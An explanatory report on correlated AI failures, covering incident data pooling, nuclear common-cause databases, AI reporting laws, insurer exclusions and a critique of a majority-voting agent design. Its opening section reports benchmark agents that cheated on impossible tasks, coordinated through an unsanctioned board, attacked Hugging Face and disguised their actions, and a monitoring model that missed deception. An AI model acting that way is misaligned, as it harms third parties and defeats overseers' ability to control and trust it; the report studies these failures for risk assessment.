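In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

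It would be easy to divide 700 by 1,200 and conclude that a shared cause makes 58% of agents fail. But the result depends on which agents the assessor counts:

| Denominator | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
| The 1,200 agents that used the board at any time | 58% |
| The 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

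The 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of July 11. Most of the other 500 were therefore probably absent during the attack, and agents that weren't exposed to it can't be counted as having resisted it.

The messages are a more serious problem because they mean the 700 decisions were not separate responses to a shared cause. Hundreds of agents switched from other work to the attack after one agent reproduced another's result and posted the reproduction on the board. Agents also recruited one another and handed out assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

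The outbreak equation from the simulations, in the version for trouble that starts in many places at once, shows how little the total reveals. A final share of 58% fits all of these cases:

| Would have joined without messages (g) | Recruits per agent (R) |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.89 |
| A single agent | 1.5 |

The equation assumes random contacts, but everyone can read the board, so the values of R are only illustrative. The strength of the common cause could be anywhere from almost nothing to 58%, and only a test with communication cut off would narrow that range.

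The participants shared causes. About 95% of them ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations. If so, the shared training made the contagion stronger, and the figure of over 90% partly reflects how similarly the copies responded to requests.

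An analyst should therefore code the incident in two stages. The first, searching for ways to cheat, was a common-mode failure caused by the faulty tasks and the shared weights together. The second, joining the attack, was largely contagion and belongs in a separate model. To measure the first stage, the analyst needs the share of agents with impossible tasks that tried to cheat before reading any message, which the published account doesn't include. OpenAI selected the largest set of transcripts (1,196) by searching for contact with the board, so that set has no comparison group of agents that never found the board. The account also omits how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so the analyst can't tell whether the research model was more likely to join the attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

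The records had gaps. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and an analyst needs those times to check whether an agent read a message before it acted. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators could not find out why. Agents had also disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases found were small tests. Operators should store logs where the agents cannot change them.

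The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. About one participant in 20 ran on the same model, so the classifier and some of the agents it classified may have had the same blind spots. Human reviewers should classify a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's labels, then compare their labels with the model's, especially for transcripts in which the model found nothing wrong.

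## Pooling failure data across providers

Suppose the providers of Model A and Model B each record bad answers in 1% of the hours in a year, or about 88 hours. If the models fail independently, their bad hours coincide less than once a year on average. If a single cause produces all the bad hours, all 88 coincide. Each provider's log looks the same in both cases, however detailed it is, so the two cases can be told apart only by comparing the logs.

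### What has to match

The comparison works only if both providers use the same clock. If they record failures by the day instead of the hour, 88 scattered bad hours a year affect about 21% of days, and two independent providers would both have a bad day about 17 times each year by chance. An error of one hour in one provider's clock hides every shared failure that lasts an hour or less.

Providers also need to define failure the same way. If a faulty filter that two providers share deletes photographs of injuries from claims, one provider might count wrongly rejected claims and the other only complaints. Complaints arrive weeks later, if at all, so the pooled record would show one provider failing and the other working normally.

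Tracing a joint failure to a shared filter requires component lineage, which is a record of the version and origin of each component an instance used. Two companies may use different product names for the same filter, so they need a common list of component codes.

The pooled data also needs exposure counts (the number of instances or demands in each time window), because a provider that reports 500 failures may have run 1,000 instances or a million.

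Even perfectly matched logs can mislead if the inputs differ. After a hard frost, both models may receive burst-pipe claims and do badly because the claims are difficult. Providers can partly correct for this by comparing failure rates within each type of task, or they can run the same test inputs on both models.

### The US nuclear database

The US nuclear industry has had to solve most of these problems. Utilities enter equipment failures in a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, and report more serious plant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most INPO records describe a single failed component, so an analyst can identify a joint failure only by combining two or more records.

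The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a coding guide from 2007, describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory search failure records for common-cause events. They sort the records by plant, system, component, type of failure and date, then look for failures close together in time. For running equipment, they compare the gap between failures with the time the equipment must run in the plant's risk model, usually 24 hours. Two failures within 24 hours get full weight, failures up to 48 hours apart get half, and failures up to 72 hours apart get a tenth. For standby equipment, they count the successful tests between the two failures.

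Analysts define what each component includes before they read any records. A diesel generator, for example, includes its engine, starting air and output breaker. Analysts also count each component only once per event. If two valves in a group of six each failed three times, counting all six failures would make it look as if the whole group had failed.

Before the central screening, every analyst did this work alone. The NRC told plant operators in *Availability of Common-Cause Failure Database* (1998) that the results of earlier studies had varied widely because analysts screened the same industry data differently. The database records how analysts interpreted each event, and a user can change that interpretation for a particular plant. Ma and colleagues write that the final reviewers come from outside the laboratory, usually from an industry organisation.

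Much of the underlying data is confidential. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS)*, only NRC staff and plant operators that belong to INPO can obtain the full database. The NRC may publish industry averages but not a particular plant's failures, according to a presentation published by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator. Outsiders can use the resulting alpha factors, but they can't check the records behind them.

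Reporting is also uneven. All utilities supply the data that a federal performance index requires, and some supply much more. An older NRC review, *Enhancements to data collection and reporting of single and multiple failure events*, found gaps where the rules required no report and where operators had not filed a required one.

A more basic limitation of the database as a model for AI is that it does not measure how often different plants fail together, because analysts collect events reactor by reactor. Even if all four diesel generators at a two-unit site have the same design defect, analysts enter one event for each unit. A pool of AI incidents would need an extra code linking reports from different providers to the same cause.

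### The international exchange

Joint failures are so rare that one country's reactors seldom provide enough data, so nine countries combine their records through an exchange run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report that these countries operate 202 reactor units, about 48% of the world total. Regulators usually submit the data. An engineering consultancy runs the database and checks the coding with a coordinator from each country.

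A country in the exchange that submits its complete experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see every other member's diesel data for the same years, even if it has few reactors or found few failures. Because access depends on completeness rather than volume, members have less reason to submit only their most striking events.

Each member also describes the groups it observed, including the number of components, how staff tested them, how long the observation lasted and how many components failed independently. These exposure data considerably affect how the failures should be interpreted. In the table, a complete failure is one that disabled every component in a group, and a group-year is one group observed for one year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

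| Equipment | Complete failures | Group-years observed | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Diesel generators | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Motor-operated valves | 10 | 32,497 | 3,250 |
| Digital control equipment | 5 | 59 | 12 |

Pumps have more complete failures than diesel generators, but the rate for generators is about four times as high. Digital equipment has the fewest complete failures but by far the highest rate, with half of its ten recorded events disabling the whole group, compared with 8% of all 2,197 events in the database. Identical software could well produce this pattern. But ten events are weak evidence, and members may have noticed and submitted the worst events first. For now, Chatri and colleagues plan to use the digital events for qualitative lessons.

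Agreeing on definitions takes time. In *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues (2004) called differences in national criteria a serious obstacle to using another country's data. The project's members now write a coding guide for each type of equipment. Getting from the first draft to the first exchange of data takes 18 months to two years, and publishing a report takes another two to four years. By then, a provider would have replaced most of its AI models several times. A pool of AI failure data would therefore need a short common form that providers could start using at once and improve later.

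The exchange is cheap to run centrally, with a budget of €155,000 a year according to NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, though this excludes what members spend on collecting their own data. New members can join only if all existing members consent, according to ICDE's *Project introduction*. Only members who have contributed can see the raw records, but the reports on lessons learned are public.

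### From pooled records to a probability

*Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes how a Nordic handbook turns these records into numbers for risk models. Analysts first check that a country has submitted all its events and all its observation time. They then grade each component in an event as failed, degraded, showing early signs of trouble, or working. A formula converts the grades into an impact vector, and the analysts use the vectors from similar groups to estimate a failure rate for each combination of components.

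For groups of four diesel generators, the rate at which all four become unable to start is 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If staff test all the generators every four weeks, a hidden fault lasts two weeks, or 336 hours, on average. The probability that all four are out of action when needed is then

1.33 × 10⁻⁷ × 336 = 0.0045%.

Even with data from several countries, the 90% range for the rate is wide, from one ten-thousandth of the average to about 4.6 times the average. Revisions can also be substantial. The second edition had twice as much data as the first, and its joint failure rates for check valves were 50–70% lower.

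Analysts have to decide which records are similar enough to combine. Håkansson and Johanson used Nordic and German data for most equipment but added battery data from other countries because the Nordic and German data had too few serious battery events. People assessing AI models face the same choice between a small, closely matched set of incidents and a larger set from models that may fail for different reasons.

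### What AI schemes collect

By late 2026, several laws and voluntary schemes covered some of the fields that an assessor needs.

| Scheme | Relevant information | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
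| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Serious incidents and the provider's investigation | National market surveillance authorities | Main duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State authorities | Takes effect in January 2027 |
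| OECD common reporting framework | 29 fields on the incident, the harm and the system | Whoever adopts the format | Voluntary; published in 2025 |
| Supplier registers under DORA, the EU's financial resilience regulation | Supplier, service, function supported and some subcontractors | Financial supervisors | Applies since January 2025 |
| Financial Stability Board's monitoring work | Suggested indicators of dependence on AI suppliers | National financial authorities | Guidance only; published in October 2025 |
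| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Member companies | Voluntary; announced in March 2025 |

The incident laws select events mostly by the severity of the harm rather than the number of instances that failed. SB 53, for example, covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. A filter fault that made 2,000 agents reject valid claims would almost certainly not qualify. California will publish anonymised summaries, but the individual reports are exempt from its public records law.

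Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report more than the Act requires. Their reports would include the dates, the model involved, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, which would help an analyst match reports from two providers. But neither the code nor any of the incident laws in the table requires a regular count of how many instances ran without trouble, so an assessor could not calculate a failure rate.

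For the insurers, DORA is the most useful scheme. If they were in the EU, each would list its technology suppliers in a register, and a supervisor who combined the registers could see that all 40 buy the same filter. DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, including how many clients were affected, so the supervisor could match the 40 reports by date and supplier. However, the registers have no field for a model's exact version, and a model inside another supplier's product appears only if the firm has to list that subcontractor.

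The OECD's framework could give countries a common set of categories, although it does not collect exposure counts. The Financial Stability Board's indicators would help supervisors see which suppliers many firms depend on, but not how often those suppliers' systems fail.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement concentrates on security and dangerous capabilities, and the member companies do not publish what they exchange. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, but they did not set out to measure how often both companies' models failed on the same input.

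*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for sharing information, even between competitors where necessary. It reports that tools for monitoring agents are still mainly confined to individual systems, though common standards for agent logs are emerging. Such standards would help align clocks and component codes, but providers would still have to agree to share the logs.

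### How selective reporting distorts β

As with the pumps, the estimated β rises to 100% if a provider reports only shared failures, and underreporting isolated failures also inflates it. Suppose a provider has 100 instance failures, 10 shared and 90 isolated, so the true β is 10%. If it reports all 10 shared failures, because they are conspicuous, but only some of the isolated ones, the estimate will be higher than 10%.

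| Isolated failures reported | Calculation | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| 45 | 10 / 55 | 18% |
| 9 | 10 / 19 | 53% |
| None | 10 / 10 | 100% |

A provider with a true β of 20% that reports every failure would look much safer than one with a β of 10% that reports only nine isolated failures. A published ranking based on these figures would favor providers that report many small failures over those that report only serious ones.

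Under-reporting can also make β look too low when a common cause affects more than one provider. Suppose two providers each have 100 incidents, 20 of which they share, and each reports a random half. Each files 50 reports, about 10 of them on shared incidents, but both providers report only about five of the same incidents. The other reports on shared incidents look like isolated failures, so the apparent share is 5/50, or 10%, instead of 20%.

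If each company independently reports a fraction q of its incidents, the apparent share of one company's incidents that also occurred at the other is q times the true share. An auditor could estimate q by checking a random sample of each company's internal records, then divide the apparent share by that estimate. This correction would be too large if both companies were more likely to report the same conspicuous incidents.

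### Four ways to share

Providers do not have to give one another their logs. The insurers' regulator could choose between four designs, or combine them.

| Design | What it can show | What leaves the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Joint incidents and their causes | Incident reports and exposure counts | Depends on complete reporting |
| Regulator's register | Which firms use the same components | Supplier and version lists | Contains no failure rates |
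| Shared test inputs | How often several models fail on the same input | Answers to test cases | Misses outages and faulty updates after the test |
| Privacy-preserving computation | Failing share across the whole market | Encrypted or scrambled counts | Nobody can check the labels or trace the cause |

With shared test inputs, a coordinator sends every provider the same 3,000 claims on the same day and marks all their systems' answers by one standard. Unlike in an outside audit by query, each provider can run the claims through the exact prompts, tools and filters that its customers use. The coordinator should keep the correct answers secret and use new claims each time, or providers could prepare for the test. It should also send some of the claims through the ordinary public service to check that providers tested the system they sell.

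A simple form of privacy-preserving computation lets providers add up their failure counts without revealing them to one another. Suppose three providers want to know how many instances failed across all three in a given hour. A provider with 120 failures splits that number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 512, −731 and 339. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two providers, which do the same with their own counts. Each provider then adds up the three parts it holds and publishes the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to the total number of failures. The providers can repeat this for the number of instances running, then divide the first total by the second to get the share that failed.

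The method needs at least three companies, because with two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Even with three, two could work out the third's figure by combining what they know. If a company enters a false count, the calculation will use it without any sign of error.

A third party is better when the aim is to find causes, because its analysts can read a report, ask questions and notice when two companies have described the same filter in different words. One way to keep the reports complete, based on the nuclear exchange, is to show detailed results for a type of task only to companies that submit all their incidents and exposure counts for it.

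### Confidentiality, competition law and labels

Exposure counts are the hardest data to obtain because they reveal how much business a provider does. Competition law generally restricts competitors from exchanging commercially sensitive information such as prices, sales volumes and plans. Current figures for each model version could show a rival which products were growing and when a new one was due. Competition authorities usually worry less about old or aggregated data, but old data has limited value when models change every few months. A third party could receive the current counts, keep them from competitors and publish only market-wide failing shares. Providers should get legal advice before setting this up.

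Matching individual cases raises privacy problems, because an analyst looking for claimants whom two insurers rejected must recognise the same person in both logs. Insurers should replace names and identity numbers with codes that depend on a secret key the analysts do not have. Without a key, anyone who knows the method could compute the code for every possible identity number and compare the results with the logs. For many purposes the regulator does not need to match people. Hourly counts by type of claim, for example, would reveal the filter fault.

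Inconsistent labels can make pooled failure data misleading. Before pooling data, the regulator should give the same 200 past decisions to reviewers at every company and compare their labels. If one company's reviewers find 20 failures and another's find 40, a difference of the same size in the pooled data is not evidence that the companies' models differ. Reviewers should repeat the test whenever the coding guide changes, and the third party should keep the original descriptions so that it can recode old incidents under the new rules.

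## Comparing deployments and reviewing an assessment

Suppose every instance in a population runs on one model, and a shock makes them all fail on 0.1% of days. The operator could move half of them to a second model with the same shock rate. For each model, shocks that hit both models account for 0.03 percentage points of that rate, and shocks that hit only that model account for the other 0.07.

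| | One model | Two models, half each |
|---|---|---|
| All instances fail | 0.1% of days | about 0.03% |
| At least half fail | 0.1% of days | about 0.17% |
| Mean failing share | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With two models, total failure happens about once every nine years instead of once every three. But days on which at least half the instances fail become more common, because a shock to either model alone is enough to cause one. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days is the same for both options, since every shock falls within that 1%.

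The choice between one model and two depends on how harm grows with the share of instances that fail. Let h be the harm when half the instances fail, as a fraction of the harm when all fail. In hundredths of the harm from a total failure, expected harm per day is 0.1 with one model and 0.03 + 0.14h with two. Splitting the instances between two models is therefore better when h is below one half.

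| How harm grows | h | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the failing share | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the square of the failing share | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| Only above a 65% mark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| In full from a 40% mark | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

When the two models have equal shock rates, the shared part affects the size of the difference but not which option is better. An assessor should therefore ask how much harm a half failure would do before paying for more tests of correlation. A less reliable second model can change which option is better. Under the squared rule, the split stops being worthwhile once the second model's shock rate exceeds 0.24%.

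Daily records could hardly settle the matter, because it would take more than eight years without a total failure to show that such failures occur on fewer than 0.1% of days. An operator also cannot eliminate the shared 0.03% by combining the two models' answers, because a correct answer cannot be selected when both are wrong, as Chen's work on the all-fail rate showed.

### Staged updates, separated groups and a fallback

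Other measures are easier to compare once the assessor splits the shock rate by cause. Suppose faulty updates cause shocks on 0.07% of days, errors that spread through shared notes on 0.02%, and inputs that both models fail on 0.01%. The last two causes make up the 0.03% that a second model would not prevent.

Staged updates can reduce the share of instances that a faulty update reaches. If the provider updates a tenth of them first, and checks on that tenth catch 80% of faults, faulty updates disable every instance on 0.014% of days instead of 0.07%. Staging also delays updates, including urgent security fixes. The 80% catch rate may be too high, because Anthropic's trial releases did not reveal the faults of 2025.

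Separating instances into groups reduces R, the number of further instances that each failed instance compromises, to zero across group boundaries. With four equal groups that can't read one another's notes, a spreading error disables at most a quarter of the population. However, agents lose any useful information in the other groups' notes, and separation doesn't protect against a faulty update that reaches all four groups.

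An independent fallback reduces the share of the work left undone after the model fails. Suppose reserve staff can take over 65% of the work, and do so in time on 90% of shock days. The assessor needs the fallback's failure rate on those days, which may be much higher than its ordinary rate. If the staff see only what a faulty filter has let through, they will make the same mistakes as the agents. The operator also has to run drills to keep the staff ready, and pay them even though they are idle nearly every day. A second model on standby would be cheaper, but it would fail in at least 30% of the shocks, because 0.03 of the 0.1 percentage points are shared.

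| Option | All fail | At least half fail | Mean failing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no measures | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two models, half each | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| One model, staged updates | 0.044% | 0.044% | 0.051% |
| One model, four separated groups | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.085% |
| One model, reserve staff | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.042% |
| One model, staged updates and separated groups | 0.024% | 0.024% | 0.036% |

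In the reserve-staff row, work that the staff complete does not count as failed. With these invented figures, staged updates and separated groups together beat the second model in every column. Those two measures would help much less if most shocks came from inputs that only one of the models handled badly. The operator should recalculate the table for the causes it faces before buying a second model.

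### How insurers have treated correlated AI losses

Insurers that cover AI failures face a similar choice. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a $1 million loss caused by AI. Its expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed $20 million. If a fault in one model causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion once in a thousand years.

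Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar point in 2025. According to The Decoder, he said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims at once. Chubb, a large insurer, warns in a guide for risk managers that AI losses may become more correlated and systemic.

Many insurers responded by seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American each asked US regulators to approve exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which drew on the Financial Times. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

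Insurers have also increasingly filed to use standard wording introduced in 2025 by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy forms for US insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. ISO's general liability exclusion took effect in January 2026, and in July ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

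By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for exclusions, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, but not all have put them into use (Phillips 2026, *Viewpoint*), so the number of filings overstates how much cover has disappeared.

An exclusion protects the insurer from correlated losses without requiring it to estimate the correlation. It also removes cover for isolated mistakes, which insurers could pool in the usual way. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach and said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

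A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits of up to $25–50 million per customer. These limits cap the size of each claim but not how many arrive at once. If 1,000 customers with $25 million limits depend on the same model, one fault could still cost $25 billion. An insurer could cap the total cover it sells to users of any one model, but CSIS reports that insurers generally can't see which models their customers run. Insurers therefore lack the inventory of shared components that any assessment has to start with.

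AI developers face the same shortage of insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic correlated losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a model fault could produce claims from thousands of companies with no common regulator. Someone would have to decide whether those claims had a single cause, as nuclear analysts do when they code common-cause events.

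### Five checks for a reviewer

An insurer, regulator or operator will often have to judge an assessment that someone else carried out. These checks run in order because a mistake in an early one can make the later figures irrelevant:

1. **Scope.** Does the population include everything that shares the component, and does the failure event match the harm?
2. **Unit of observation.** How many separate inputs, updates or shocks does the estimate rest on, as opposed to runs?
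3. **Tail metric.** Does the main figure show how often failures reach the level at which the decision changes?
4. **Sensitivity to β.** What happens to the result if the share of failures with a common cause is zero, a plausible middle value or one?
5. **Age of the data.** Do the model versions, prompts and inputs match those now in use?

The Six Sigma Agent, a January 2026 design for business software, is a good test case because its designers state their formulas. The software breaks a job into small steps, gives each step to several language-model agents and takes the majority answer. Its target is 3.4 errors per million steps, a standard from manufacturing. The designers report that five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, reduce the error rate to 0.11%, and that expanding to 13 agents when votes are close meets the target.

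The scope is too narrow because the error formula counts only the agents' own mistakes. All the agents working on a step receive the same task description and the same results from earlier steps, so if the planning software splits the job badly, every agent answers the wrong question. The designers acknowledge that reliability depends on how well the software divides the work, but the 3.4 per million figure does not include this risk.

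An appendix derives the error rates from the binomial formula, which assumes independent agents, so the rates aren't evidence of independence. Confirming a rate of 3.4 errors per million by testing would take about 880,000 separate steps without an error. The binomial formula also gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 independent agents, not 3.4.

The number of errors per million steps can be the same whether mistakes are scattered or come in a burst, which limits its use as a tail metric. A company that runs a million steps a month might see three or four unrelated errors every month, or none for years and then hundreds in an afternoon.

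### The tolerance of 0.99

The most serious fault concerns correlation. The designers say that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target. Their own bound on the system's error rate is

(1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where p is one agent's error rate and P is the rate at which a majority of independent agents would be wrong. The formula describes agents that share one outcome on a fraction ρ of steps and err independently on the rest, so here ρ equals β. For 11 agents, P is 5.8 per million. At a correlation of 0.99 the bound is

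0.01 × 0.0000058 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%,

more than 14,000 times the target and almost as bad as a single agent.

The mistake is in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to the target T and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (T − P) / (p − P).

The designers have p − T in the numerator instead. For 11 agents, the correct numerator is negative because even independent agents would miss the target. This is consistent with another theorem in the same paper, which requires 13 agents at this error rate. With 13 agents, the highest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

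The designers report a correlation of about 0.08 between agents from different model families. The average correlation among Kohli's nine models, most of them also from different families, was 0.39.

| Correlation | Bound with 5 agents | Bound with 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.39 | 2.0% | 1.95% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Voting still helps at a correlation of 0.08, where five agents make about a tenth as many errors as one. But increasing the number to 13 brings little further benefit, so an operator would do better to spend the money on agents that make different mistakes. The software adds agents only when the first five disagree, so it adds none when all five make the same mistake.

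Even these figures may be too low, because the formula is not an upper bound. Suppose that on 9.2% of steps, six of the 11 agents, chosen at random each time, give the same wrong answer, and that all 11 are right on the rest. Each agent is then wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation is 0.47. The formula gives a majority error rate of 2.4%, but the actual rate is 9.2%.

The data are also old. They come from GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their wrong answers. An operator with newer models would therefore have to measure the correlation again. The reviewer should also look for a later version of the paper, in case the designers have corrected the formula.
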